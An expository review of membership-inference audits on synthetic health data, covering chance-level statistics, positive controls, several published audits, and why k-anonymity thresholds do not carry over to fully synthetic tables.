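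An attacker may also need less information about an unusual patient than about a typical one. To exploit the stretched range, the attacker only needs to know that someone had a 2-million-dollar bill, and the insurer that paid it knows this. The insurer probably also knows which hospital sent the bill, so it would gain little from learning that the patient is in that hospital's general dataset. It would learn more if the dataset covered only people in a drug trial or patients at a specialist clinic.

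The attack by Guepin and colleagues had some success without reference data, so the need for such data is less of an obstacle than it seems. But the attack was 62.8% accurate on vulnerable people, far below the near-certainty of the worst Texas case.

An outlier audit can test whether the protection extends to every patient, but it cannot forecast how many patients will be harmed, because how often anyone would try an attack is unknown. *Achilles' Heels* argues that whether every patient is protected is the relevant question in law, because rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require a data holder to consider everyone's protection when judging whether a release is anonymous. On that reading, a hospital would have to take account of a single patient with a privacy gain near zero, however well protected the others are.

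## What have membership audits of synthetic patient records found?

In published audits of synthetic patient records, attack performance ranges from chance to an AUC of 0.91. Some of the chance results are weak evidence of safety because the attacks were unlikely to detect a leak. In one 2026 audit, several attacks did no better than chance even when the auditors gave them the real training data.

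### A Korean cohort seen through a disease classifier

In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that membership inference performed close to chance. Their data came from a cohort study of 5,831 people in rural Korea, with 20 columns for each person: 13 laboratory values, five diagnoses, age and sex. They trained CTGAN and a variational autoencoder on nine-tenths of the people, kept the other tenth as non-members, and rotated the groups until everyone had been a non-member once. They repeated this procedure with five random seeds.

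Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic records to predict diabetes, hyperlipidemia, hypertension or stroke. The attacker had access to the synthetic data only through this classifier, and could query it about a real person and use its confidence to guess whether that person was in the generator's training data. Kim and colleagues call this a shadow-model attack, but they did not train practice copies of the generator with and without a target.

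Across the four diseases and two generators, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.496 to 0.502. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified between 4.6% and 5.2% of members, about as many as guessing would.

A trace of one patient would reach this attacker only if the generator passed it on to the synthetic records and the classifier then learned it from them. The classifier learned very little. After training on synthetic records, it separated people with a disease from people without it with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.54 to 0.63 after training on the real records.

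The attack may also have used the wrong score, the predicted probability of disease. The paper reports a calibration gap, which measures how far the attack's scores are from the true share of members. For the autoencoder's data, the gap was 0.889 for stroke, 0.847 for diabetes and about 0.80 for the two more common conditions. If nine in ten of the people tested were members, using predicted probability of disease as the score would produce this pattern, with a gap a little under 0.9 that shrinks as the disease becomes more common. In that case, the attack would work only if members had a higher predicted risk of disease than non-members. Memorisation gives no reason to expect that, because it would raise the predicted risk for members who are ill and lower it for the many who are well.

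Kim and colleagues also measured the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic one. The median distance was the same for members and non-members, which is evidence against wholesale copying. They then used the 99th percentile of these distances to describe the 1% of people most at risk. But a large distance means that no synthetic record resembles the person, so this percentile describes the people who look safest. Anyone with a near-copy in the release would be around the 1st percentile, which they don't report. Their finding that risk is uneven is therefore based on the wrong percentile. Yao and colleagues also found that distance measures are poor predictors of whether an attack will succeed.

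They also calculated how strongly each record influenced the parameters of an autoencoder. The median influence among training records was about 0.06, but the ten most influential records averaged between 0.68 and 1.23, depending on the disease. Those ten people would be natural targets for a full shadow-model attack, which the audit did not include.

Kim and colleagues argue that their attack could have detected meaningful leakage, but they did not test this on data known to leak.

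### How large an advantage do random scores give?

The same audit reports a membership advantage of 0.024 to 0.030, which is what an attack with random scores would produce. Random scores give a value above 0 because the figure is the largest difference between TPR and FPR over all possible thresholds, so this result is not evidence of a small leak.

An auditor who reports the maximum difference between TPR and FPR will almost always report a positive number, even if the scores are random. As the threshold moves down the ranked list, each member it passes raises the TPR slightly and each non-member raises the FPR, so the difference fluctuates above and below zero.

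With n members and m non-members, the chance that the best advantage of a random score exceeds a is approximately

exp(−2a² × nm / (n + m))

Averaging over this distribution gives an expected best advantage of about

0.63 / √(nm / (n + m))

where 0.63 is the square root of π/8. Statisticians know the quantity as the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a measure of how much two samples differ.

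Ten-fold splitting of 5,831 people leaves about 583 non-members and 5,248 members in each run. The published counts fit this split, since each test set contains about 18 of the 185 people with diabetes. With groups of these sizes, the expected advantage is 0.027 even if nothing leaks. The eight advantages that Kim and colleagues report average 0.028, so they are not evidence of a leak.

| Members | Non-members | Average best advantage from random scores | Exceeded by luck in 5% of tests |
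|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.089 | 0.173 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| 5,248 | 583 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

The chance level depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so the 5,248 members in the Korean audit do not make up for having only 583 non-members. An advantage of 0.15 at the best threshold would be compatible with guessing in a test of only 200 people, but the clinic's first audit had the same advantage with 20,000 people, which was far beyond chance.

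An auditor can find the chance level without the formula by shuffling the member and non-member labels, recalculating the best advantage, and repeating this a thousand times. Shuffling also handles tied scores, for which the formula is only approximate. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the threshold on one group of people and measure the advantage on another, so that random scores give an average advantage of zero.

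### Intensive-care records and the 500-sample threshold

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) ran a broader audit with a similar result in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They used intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital records. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, at 288 time points. The full training set had 21,057 stays by 16,320 patients, and the non-members came from a slightly larger group of other patients. They tested four generators: GHOSTS (a GAN), HALO (a language model), KoVAE (a variational autoencoder) and Diffusion-TS (a diffusion model).

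They chose eight attacks, all related to the nearest-distance, neighbour-counting, DOMIAS and LOGAN attacks. Four used only the synthetic data, and four also used real reference records. None involved shadow copies of the generator.

When the generator had more than 500 training samples, every attack did no better than chance. Below 500, some attacks succeeded, and Diffusion-TS leaked the most. The results were similar when the auditors attacked only the patients' fixed attributes, such as age, sex and length of stay. Leakage also coincided with overfitting. With few training samples, Diffusion-TS produced records that were much closer to its training data than to the held-out data.

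The attacks on small training sets worked about as well when the reference records came from eICU, a database covering many other US hospitals. An attacker does not need records from the hospital that published the synthetic data, so reference data is easier to obtain than hospitals might assume, at least where intensive-care units record the same measurements in similar ways.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous under reasonable conditions, and they call 500 samples a moderate requirement. They also warn that the threshold may differ for other datasets. It does differ for Texas hospital records, since Stadler and colleagues exposed outliers in synthetic data from generators trained on 1,000 of them.

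Several choices in the audit favoured a near-chance result. Each stay is represented by 2,592 numbers, and for most attacks the auditors first compressed these to 40, which may have removed the details that distinguish one patient from another. They acknowledge that they did not measure how the compression affects the risk. They also scored each stay separately, although patients had 1.3 stays on average and an attacker could combine evidence from a patient's different stays. The main result is an AUC averaged over everyone, which would hide a few exposed patients.

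Earlier audits of hospital-record generators, usually run by the generators' own designers, shared this last weakness. HALO's designers tested it in *Synthesize high-dimensional longitudinal electronic health records via hierarchical autoregressive language model* (2023), using 100,000 training records and 100,000 others. In one attack, they labelled the 100,000 records that the model gave the highest probability as members. With so many records, the standard error of the accuracy is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the test measures average leakage precisely. But 100 fully exposed patients would have raised the accuracy by only 0.025 points, well within that error.

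*EHR-Safe* (2023), which describes another generator, reports tests of re-identification and attribute inference as well as membership inference. It presents these three as the risks that keep hospitals from sharing ordinary anonymised data.

### Attacks that fail on the training data itself

As a positive control, Zhumagambetov and colleagues replaced the synthetic data with the real training data and ran the attacks again. A working attack should succeed easily, because every member then has an exact copy in the release.

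On the time series, two of the four attacks that use reference data failed this control whenever the training set had more than 250 samples. These were LOGAN and a version of DOMIAS that estimates densities with a neural network. A third attack, which compares a person's distance to the synthetic data with their distance to the reference data, worked on small training sets but did no better than chance at 16,000 samples. The fourth, a simpler version of DOMIAS, passed, but its performance dropped sharply when the auditors supplied only 80% of the training records.

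For large training sets, therefore, most of the near-chance results from the better-informed attackers reflect weak attacks, so they are not evidence about the synthetic data. The results from the distance attacks are more informative, because those attacks could find members when there were any to find. Zhumagambetov and colleagues suggest that the neural network could not estimate densities for this kind of data, and they could not reproduce its published performance.

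Passing such a control is only a minimum requirement, since exact copies are the easiest leak to detect. The clinic with 10,000 patients could run a harder test by replacing 100 of its synthetic records with copies of real members' records. A nearest-distance attack would give those 100 people the highest scores, but the AUC would barely change. An auditor who had planned to report only the AUC would then know to report the highest scores as well.

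A failed attack can also appear in a results table as a risk of zero. In *On the Trade-Off between Fidelity, Utility and Privacy of Synthetic Patient Data*, Adams, Birkenbihl and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could single out individuals in three datasets, using a toolkit that compares each attack with random guessing. On two of the datasets, the reported risk was 0.00 for every generator. They marked these zeros as failed tests because neither the attack nor the guessing had found anyone. A reader who overlooked the marks would take the zeros for the best possible result.

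### Gene-expression data from cancer patients

A benchmark of synthetic gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample, found much stronger leaks. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods on 978 genes from two groups of patients, about 1,000 with breast cancer and about 5,000 with various cancers. The project grew out of a public competition in which some teams made synthetic data and others attacked the data.

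The attackers had the released data and, for the larger group only, some real reference records. Öztürk and colleagues ran distance, density and classifier attacks and reported the most successful one for each generator. The table leaves out the methods with added privacy noise. Its last column compares how well classifiers trained on synthetic and real data predict the type of cancer, where 1 means they do equally well.

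| Generator | AUC of the best attack | Usefulness, breast cancer / all cancers |
|---|---|---|
| CVAE and CVAE-GMM (variational autoencoders) | Up to 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Embedded Diffusion | Up to 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| WGAN-GP | Up to 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.98 |
| MVN (multivariate normal distribution) | Up to 0.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| NMF (matrix factorisation) | Low | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| CTGAN | Near 0.5 | 0.33 / 0.09 |

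Membership-inference attacks on CTGAN performed near chance because the model had learned little about the patients. A classifier trained on its synthetic data was almost useless, and the data reproduced none of the differences in gene activity between cancer types. An auditor who looked only at privacy would have ranked CTGAN among the best models.

However, MVN, which keeps only each gene's average activity and the correlations between genes, leaked far less than the autoencoders and was at least as useful for prediction. It still leaked some information, because describing the relationships among 978 genes takes almost 480,000 numbers, and when these are estimated from about 1,000 patients, each patient affects the result. The autoencoders were better at recovering differences in gene activity, so the choice is harder for researchers who need those differences.

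These results also contradict a general threshold of 500 training samples. The generators that leaked most were trained on many more patients than that, but with 978 columns for each one. The number of patients needed for safety depends on how much data the generator is trained on for each patient.

Picking the most successful of several attacks raises the score expected by chance, just as picking the best threshold does. If each round of the breast cancer test compared about 800 members with 200 non-members, the standard error of a single AUC would be about 0.02. The best of several attacks that only guess at random could then easily reach an AUC of 0.53, but not 0.91.

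Some of the other figures cannot be right as they stand. Öztürk and colleagues report that the best attack on Embedded Diffusion and WGAN-GP found up to 72% of members at an FPR of 10%. Because the TPR cannot fall as the FPR rises, such an attack must have an AUC of at least 0.65 (0.72 × 0.9), yet they put the highest AUC at 0.57. They also report that DOMIAS found nearly all the members for CTGAN at an FPR of 10%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.9, but they describe CTGAN's AUC as near chance. They interpret the DOMIAS result as a sign that the generator had collapsed. Large numbers of tied scores could also produce it, since a threshold may then label far more than 10% of non-members as members. The autoencoder figures, an AUC of 0.91 and 92% of members found, are compatible.

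The autoencoders serve as a positive control in the benchmark. Attacks that succeeded against them failed against NMF on the same patients, so those failures are some evidence of safety. However, LOGAN stayed near chance throughout the benchmark, as it did on the intensive-care records, so a near-chance result from LOGAN alone is weak evidence of safety.

In experiments with six generators of synthetic genomic data, none combined high usefulness with strong privacy. CanPath, Canada's largest population health cohort, has since tested genomic data made with the generator HAPNEST. Schaessens Coleman (2026) presents that test in *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* as a warning against assuming that synthetic health data are safe to share.

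### Records rewritten from real ones

The membership-inference risk is higher when each synthetic record starts from one real patient. *Membership inference attacks against synthetic health data* (Zhang, Yan and Malin, 2022) compared fully synthetic records with partially synthetic ones, which keep some of a real patient's values and replace the rest. The real records came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and All of Us, a US research programme. The attack was very successful on the partially synthetic data, while the fully synthetic data were only marginally vulnerable.

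In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) started with 4,033 real hospital discharge summaries that already had names and other identifiers removed. They extracted key phrases from each summary and asked GPT-3.5 to write a new note containing them in the same order. Each synthetic note had new wording but still described one real patient.

They then trained a classifier on the synthetic notes to assign 50 common diagnosis codes. The attacker submitted a real note to this classifier, received 50 probabilities, and used them to guess whether the note had been one of the originals. For comparison, the researchers ran the same attack on a classifier trained on the real notes:

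| The classifier learned from | Attacker's advantage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic notes, up to 1,000 key phrases each | 0.35 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Synthetic notes, up to 500 key phrases each | 0.34 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Synthetic notes, up to 250 key phrases each | 0.32 to 0.34 | 0.71 to 0.72 |

Rewriting the notes removed very little of the risk. With 4,033 members and 1,729 non-members, random scores would give a best advantage of only about 0.02. The attack also worked on the real notes, which certainly contain the members, so that run serves as a positive control.

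Kim and colleagues also attacked through a classifier and found nothing. But the classifier for the notes was much more accurate and gave the attacker 50 probabilities about each patient. It also learned from notes that each repeated hundreds of phrases about one person, whereas the Korean generators learned from all the patients' data together.

Sarkar and colleagues gave their attacker an unusual advantage by training the attack on some of the true members and non-members, rather than on a separate shadow model, and testing it on others. An outsider could not do this, so the results describe a worst case. An outsider who had only the notes would also need to train a classifier on them first, but could compare the text of the notes directly. Sarkar and colleagues did not test how much that comparison would reveal.

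A hospital that never trains a model on its notes can still leak information about them by using them in prompts. *Membership Disclosure Evaluation for Synthetic Clinical Text Generated by LLM* points out that an attack may reveal which real notes appeared as examples in the prompt. In an audit of such a system, the members are the patients whose notes the hospital put into prompts.

Canaries, the artificial records that auditors plant in training data, failed to reveal a serious leak in the audit by Amin and colleagues. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. A model asked for ordinary text rarely writes anything like a canary made of strange text, so such a canary has little effect. Canaries that begin like normal documents and end in an unlikely way gave stronger results. The experiments used general text, but a hospital could plant notes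 that begin like its own discharge summaries.

AI agents may eventually run such audits, but Eniolade's July 2026 study of agents as clinical security auditors covers prediction models, not synthetic records.

### Shadow models on hospital and registry data

Adams and colleagues ran the full shadow-model attack on three datasets: 50,000 Texas hospital discharges, more than 40,000 German patients with glioblastoma (a severe brain tumour), and 690 participants in a US study of Alzheimer's disease. In each dataset, they targeted the three records furthest from the average and three close to it. Their generators included BayesianNet (a Bayesian network) and VAMBN (a model designed for clinical studies that follow patients over time).

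The average privacy gain was about 1 in all three datasets, so the attacker typically did no better than guessing. Some outliers in the Texas data were more exposed, particularly with BayesianNet and VAMBN. In the German cancer registry, outliers were as safe as typical patients. Results for the Alzheimer's study varied widely from run to run, so individual participants may have been at higher risk than the average suggests.

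It is fortunate that the registry showed no leak, because membership in it reveals a brain tumour, while membership in the Texas data reveals only a hospital stay. The registry may be safer because all its patients have the same disease and few of them stand out. The quality of the synthetic data does not explain the difference. BayesianNet scored 82 out of 100 for preserving correlations between columns on the registry and 44 on the Texas data, yet only the Texas data showed a leak.

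Testing three outliers per dataset is not enough to show that everyone else is safe. Adams and colleagues may also have missed vulnerable people because they chose the outliers by distance from the average record. This method finds patients with extreme values, but it can overlook the unusual combinations of ordinary values that the neighbour-based score in *Achilles' Heels* detects.

Adams and colleagues also had no separate positive control to show that their classifier could detect a leak. The exposed outliers in the Texas dataset provide some evidence that it could, but only for that dataset.

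### Comparing the designs

| Audit | Data | Training size | Attack | Result | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Korean health cohort, 20 columns | About 5,248 people | Confidence of a disease classifier trained on synthetic data | AUC 0.496 to 0.502 | None |
| Zhumagambetov and colleagues | Intensive-care time series | Up to 21,057 stays | Eight distance, density and classifier attacks | Chance above 500 samples, leaks below | Training data used as the release; several attacks failed |
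| Öztürk and colleagues | Activity of 978 genes in cancer patients | Most of about 1,000 or 5,000 people | Best of several distance, density and classifier attacks | AUC from about 0.5 to 0.91, depending on the generator | Leaky generators in the same benchmark |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Discharge summaries rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 4,033 notes | Outputs of a diagnosis classifier trained on synthetic notes | Advantage 0.32 to 0.35 | Same attack on real notes, advantage 0.37 |
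| Adams and colleagues | Texas hospitals, German cancer registry, Alzheimer's study | Samples from 50,000, over 40,000 and 690 people | Shadow models, six targets per dataset | Near chance on average, some Texas outliers exposed | None separate; Texas outliers give partial evidence |

Training size does not explain these differences. The rewritten notes leaked membership information with 4,033 patients, while the Korean data appeared safe with about 5,248 people and the intensive-care data with just over 500 samples. The number of columns and how closely each synthetic record resembles one real patient appear to matter more, but this comparison is loose because no two of these audits used the same attack on the same kind of data.

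The two audits with the clearest near-chance results, by Kim and colleagues and by Zhumagambetov and colleagues, averaged over everyone and did not separately test the people most likely to be exposed. Neither audit trained copies of the generator. Adams and colleagues trained copies and tested outliers, and they found leaks in one of three datasets.

Computing time is a likely reason why such attacks are rare. The intensive-care audit took about seven days on a workstation with one graphics processor, even though its attacks needed no extra generators.

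## How does a membership audit compare with a k-anonymity threshold?

K-anonymity requires at least k records to share each combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in a table. Hospitals used this rule to release patient records long before they began to publish synthetic ones, and they may want to apply it to synthetic records too. A laptop can check it in seconds by counting, whereas the intensive-care audit ran for a week. But k-anonymity limits how well an attacker can match a person to a row, and no row in a fully synthetic table belongs to any person.

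### Six patients

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the six invented records below. It assumes an outsider could find out a patient's age, sex and postcode, so it treats these three columns as quasi-identifiers.

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Nights in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Woman | 4011 | 2 | Asthma |
| 36 | Woman | 4013 | 9 | Diabetes |
| 38 | Woman | 4018 | 3 | Depression |
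| 52 | Man | 4021 | 4 | HIV |
| 57 | Man | 4024 | 6 | HIV |
| 71 | Man | 4029 | 5 | HIV |

Every combination of age, sex and postcode is unique, so k is 1. A neighbour who knows that the hospital treated a 57-year-old man from postcode 4024 can find his row and learn that he has HIV.

The hospital can raise k by generalisation, which replaces an exact value with a broader one, or by suppression, which deletes a value or a whole record. With ten-year age bands and only the first three digits of the postcode, the women form a group of three and the men in their fifties a group of two, but the 71-year-old is still alone. Since k is the size of the smallest group, it is still 1. Deleting the 71-year-old would give k = 2 at the cost of a patient. Widening the men's age band to 50–79 would give k = 3 at the cost of some detail about age. The hospital chooses the wider band:

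| Age | Sex | Postcode | Nights in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | Woman | 401* | 2 | Asthma |
| 30–39 | Woman | 401* | 9 | Diabetes |
| 30–39 | Woman | 401* | 3 | Depression |
| 50–79 | Man | 402* | 4 | HIV |
| 50–79 | Man | 402* | 6 | HIV |
| 50–79 | Man | 402* | 5 | HIV |

The neighbour now finds three rows that could belong to the 57-year-old and has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. In general, an attacker who knows only the quasi-identifiers has at most a 1/k chance of a correct match. *Anonymising Clinical Data for Secondary Use* (Ferreira, Harbron and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most commonly used measure of re-identification risk. It is a worst case over patients, because the smallest group determines it and patients in larger groups are harder to match.

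The one-in-three figure assumes that the neighbour knows the man is in the table. Ferreira and colleagues call the risk in this case prosecutor risk. They call it journalist risk when the attacker knows only that the target belongs to some wider population, and the size of the group in that population then matters more than its size in the table. Sarmin and colleagues give the example of a group of five records whose quasi-identifiers fit 100 people in the population, which makes the chance of a correct match 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 5.

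A k-anonymous table can also reveal membership. Sarmin and colleagues give the chance that a target is in it as

(records in the table with the target's quasi-identifiers) / (people in the population with those quasi-identifiers)

If 12 men aged 50–79 live in the 402 area, each has a 25% chance of being one of the three in the table. If only three such men live there, all of them must be in it. Raising k does not prevent this, because a table that covers every resident of a region could have k = 500 and still confirm that each resident is in it.

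### The 0.09 limit

The usual limit on re-identification risk is 0.09 for the clinical reports that drug companies submit to regulators. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada both publish such reports, and EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) describe 0.09 as the threshold that both agencies' guidance encourages. Ferreira and colleagues convert this threshold to a minimum group size of 11. But 1/11 is 0.0909, so keeping the risk at or below 0.09 would require a group of at least 12.

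The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, has a similar rule for published counts. Researchers who use its data may not display a table cell that represents between one and ten people. The rule applies to totals rather than to individual records, but the minimum is again 11.

Whether a release meets the 0.09 limit depends partly on which population the company counts. The EMA instructions allow it to use patients in a single trial, patients in similar trials, or everyone with the condition in a geographic area. Suppose four patients in a trial share the same quasi-identifiers. Within the trial, the risk is 1/4, or 0.25, and the release fails. If similar trials include eight more patients with those quasi-identifiers, the risk is 1/12, or 0.083, and the release passes. The choice of population has a similar effect on the F1 score in the partitioning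 method.

Ferreira and colleagues consider smaller groups acceptable where researchers sign an agreement and work in a secure environment, because an attack is less likely there. They describe a rule for such cases that requires a minimum group size of three and an average of at least ten.

Companies have not always calculated the risk. EMA's slide deck *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* counts 29 sets of reports on drugs that were neither generics nor treatments for rare diseases. In 26 of them, the company judged the risk qualitatively, for example as "low", and only two gave a calculated figure. Companies that use a qualitative method must now justify it, and EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) makes the form for reporting methods and results mandatory.

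### How a table can pass and still reveal a diagnosis

The table of six patients has k = 3, but it still reveals the 57-year-old's diagnosis. The neighbour can't tell which of the three rows is his, but all three men have HIV. A rule called l-diversity addresses this by requiring every group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive column. The men's group fails even at l = 2. The hospital could fix this by merging the men and women into one group of six, half of whom have HIV, but then researchers couldn't compare the sexes or age groups.

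Two different diagnoses in a group may not be enough either. Ferreira and colleagues describe a condition that affects 10% of a population but 90% of one group in the released table. Some people in the group don't have the condition, but anyone who can place a person in the group learns that they probably do. A stricter rule, t-closeness, limits how far the distribution of the sensitive column in any group may differ from its distribution in the whole table. Each of these rules gives more protection than the one before and removes more information.

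An attacker who knows more than the quasi-identifiers can also defeat k-anonymity. Suppose a colleague of the 36-year-old woman remembers that she was in hospital for nine nights. Only one of the three women's rows has a nine-night stay, so the colleague learns with certainty that she has diabetes, even though the calculated risk was one in three.

The hospital could add length of stay to the quasi-identifiers, but the groups shrink quickly as columns are added. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, ten age bands, two sexes and 20 areas give 400 combinations, with an average of 25 patients in each. Adding 30 diagnosis groups gives 12,000 combinations, more than there are patients. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a clinical trial of typical size can share only a few quasi-identifiers and still meet the threshold. They don't count most laboratory results as quasi-identifiers because these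 do not usually identify anyone. That is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, but an insurer that paid for the tests may know the results.

Under the European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one recipient but not for another. The Board also warns that re-identification is more likely to succeed with individual records that have many columns and fine detail, as hospital records often do.

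### Why the threshold does not carry over

In an anonymised table, every row describes a real patient, so 1/k is the chance of finding the correct match. A fully synthetic table has no correct match, and if a row has the same age, sex and postcode as the 57-year-old, the resemblance may be a coincidence or the generator may have copied his record. The size of the group doesn't show which. On a synthetic table, k therefore measures only how rare the combinations of values are among the synthetic rows.

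Templ and Thees give an example in *riskutility*, a paper about a software package for measuring disclosure risk. They invented 500 people by drawing each one's age, sex, education, region and income at random. They then drew a second table of 500 in the same way, without using the first, and treated it as the synthetic version. When they checked the second table for k-anonymity, the software reported k = 1. No row belonged to a group of five or more, and 366 rows were unique. The software rated the risk as high because unique records "can be directly identified".

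The k-anonymity verdict is wrong for the second table. That table contains no information about the people in the first, so no attack on it could do better than chance. Templ and Thees explain that the four quasi-identifiers allow 2,040 combinations, so unique rows are expected among 500 people and are not a problem in themselves.

No row of a synthetic dataset belongs to a real person, but Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) warn that synthetic data are not necessarily anonymised. In *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies*, expert advice for the European bodies that will grant access to health data, they recommend assessing the risks of re-identification and of inferring sensitive information for both synthetic and anonymised data.

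### A high k with a leak, and a low k without one

A synthetic table can easily pass a k-anonymity check and still reveal who was in the training data. Suppose a generator has memorised its 200 training records and returns each one five times when the hospital asks for 1,000 synthetic records. The table has k of at least 5, whichever columns the hospital counts as quasi-identifiers. An attacker who has a target's record only needs to look for it in the release. If it is there, the target was almost certainly a member, so the attacker's advantage is close to 1.

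A hospital would probably notice the copies, but a less obvious leak can also pass a k-anonymity threshold. In the earlier example, one patient's 2-million-dollar bill doubles the average of the smaller synthetic bills. If the quasi-identifiers are sex and four age bands of similar size, 1,000 synthetic patients would put about 125 rows in each of the eight combinations. Then k would be around 100 whether or not that patient was in the training data, although the doubled average shows that someone with a huge bill was.

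Suppose a generator ignores the hospital's patients and draws every value at random from national statistics. It gives each synthetic person an exact date of birth, a full postcode and a height in millimetres, so all 1,000 rows are unique and k is 1. The table leaks nothing because no patient's record affects the output, so a membership-inference attack would label members and non-members as members at the same rate. The hospital could raise k by rounding the values, but this would not improve privacy.

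| Synthetic table | k | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Each training record copied five times | At least 5 | Close to 1 |
| Bills drawn from the range in the training data | Around 100 | High for the patient with the largest bill, near 0 for most others |
| Values drawn at random from national statistics | 1 | 0 |

The anonymisation steps can still be useful before training. Sarmin and colleagues describe a method published by NHS England that groups detailed values, caps large numbers and removes rare values and combinations in the real data, then trains a Bayesian network to produce synthetic records. The removed values cannot reach the generator, but a patient's record could still affect the correlations it learns, so the hospital would need to audit the release as well.

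### Testing both with the same attack

Researchers can run a membership attack on an anonymised table as well as on a synthetic one. Stadler and colleagues did this by adapting the NHS preparation steps into a sanitiser for releasing real records. It grouped detailed categories, made dates and places less precise, deleted rows with rare categories and capped numbers at the 95th percentile of each column. It also enforced k-anonymity on the demographic columns, with k = 10.

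They applied it to samples of 1,000 Texas hospital patients and attacked the same five outliers as in their tests of synthetic data. The attacker first looked for a single row that matched the target and, if there was none, used the shadow-model attack.

The sanitiser protected some outliers and exposed others. Two of the five outliers had a privacy gain (1 minus the attacker's advantage) of at least 0.8 against all three versions of the attack. The other three had a gain of 0.3 or less against at least one version, so with that version the attacker was right at least 85% of the time. For the same three people, synthetic data from BayNet gave a gain of at least 0.48, so the attacker was right at most 76% of the time. But one outlier had a higher gain against the correlation-based attack in the sanitised data (1.0) than in BayNet's data (0.62).

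The split arises because the sanitiser either deletes a patient's row, leaving almost no trace, or publishes it with most of its columns intact. Setting k = 10 limits the chance of matching a patient on the demographic columns to 1 in 10, but the attacker also used the hospital charges and other columns.

Stadler and colleagues count the sanitiser's predictability as an advantage over generators, because a hospital can tell in advance which patients' rows the sanitiser is likely to delete.

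They also tested whether an attacker could infer a patient's length of stay. For three of the five outliers, the sanitised data gave a privacy gain of 0.2 or less over publishing the raw records, while synthetic data gave almost complete protection. Neither release added much protection for race, because the raw records already gave the attacker little advantage.

The sanitised data were more useful, however. A classifier predicting risk of death was right for 72.2% of patients when trained on the raw records, 70.5% when trained on the sanitised records, and 68.0% when trained on BayNet's synthetic records. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data do not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation.

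### The dispute over the comparison

Sarmin and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They object to the missing outliers in the non-member datasets and to the different starting points of the sanitised and synthetic data. Stadler and colleagues capped large numbers before releasing the sanitised records but not before training the generators, although the NHS method caps them in both cases. A few very large bills could therefore distort the synthetic data but not the sanitised data.

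This objection matters more for usefulness than for privacy. Even without capping, BayNet protected the three most exposed outliers better than the sanitiser did, and capping their bills before training should have made them harder to find. The missing outliers probably inflated the attacker's success against both kinds of release, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Sarmin and colleagues repeated the comparison with capping on both sides and four values of k. They tested privacy in two ways. In the main test, they trained a classifier on each release to predict risk of death, then attacked the classifier. They also reran the attack on the five outliers, this time with another outlier in each non-member dataset, and counted how many of the five the attacker could detect with a precision of at least 60%. These are their results for the Texas data:

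| Release | Classifier accuracy | Attacker's advantage against the classifier | Outliers detected, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised, k = 5 | 68% | 0.81 | 4 |
| Sanitised, k = 10 | 65% | 0.78 | 3 |
| Sanitised, k = 15 | 65% | 0.76 | 3 |
| Sanitised, k = 20 | 64% | 0.73 | 2 |
| BayNet, four settings | 72% | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0 |
| TabDDPM, four settings | 63% | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0 |

BayNet did better than the sanitiser on every measure in the table, and TabDDPM had the lowest advantage but lost some accuracy. The sanitiser's accuracy fell as k rose because it deleted more rows. At k = 20, its classifier was hardly better than one that always predicts the most common answer.

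The figures for advantage are harder to trust. Sarmin and colleagues also tested PrivBayes, the differentially private version of BayNet, with epsilon set to 0.1. A generator that meets this privacy guarantee cannot give an attacker an advantage above about 0.11 when members and non-members come from the same population. The measured advantage was 0.75, even though the classifier trained on the PrivBayes data had learned so little that it was right for only 23% of patients. Sarmin and colleagues had criticised other results that exceeded the theoretical limit, and blamed a difference between the member and non-member data. A similar difference may have raised the figures in their own test.

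The attack also defined members differently for the two kinds of release. For the sanitised data, they were the rows used to train the classifier, while for the synthetic data they were the patients whose records had trained the generator, and the classifier had never seen those records. The classifier was a random forest, which usually fits its training rows very closely, so the sanitised data were likely to look worse. The test shows what a hospital would reveal by publishing such a classifier. If the hospital publishes the table instead, the count of detected outliers is more relevant.

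That count also favours synthetic data, but it is weak evidence. At 80% precision, the attack detected no outliers in either kind of release. Sarmin and colleagues also acknowledge that adding an outlier to every non-member dataset does not reproduce the real population. Doing so may make the attack harder than it would be in practice, just as leaving out all outliers made it easier.

Raising k did not reliably improve protection. On the Adult census table and a table of credit card customers, the main attack was more successful at k = 10 than at k = 5. Sarmin and colleagues suggest that the sanitiser may delete ordinary records and leave the unusual ones, or that a classifier trained on fewer rows may memorise more of each. They conclude that at least one generator beat k-anonymity on each of their three datasets, but that not every generator does.

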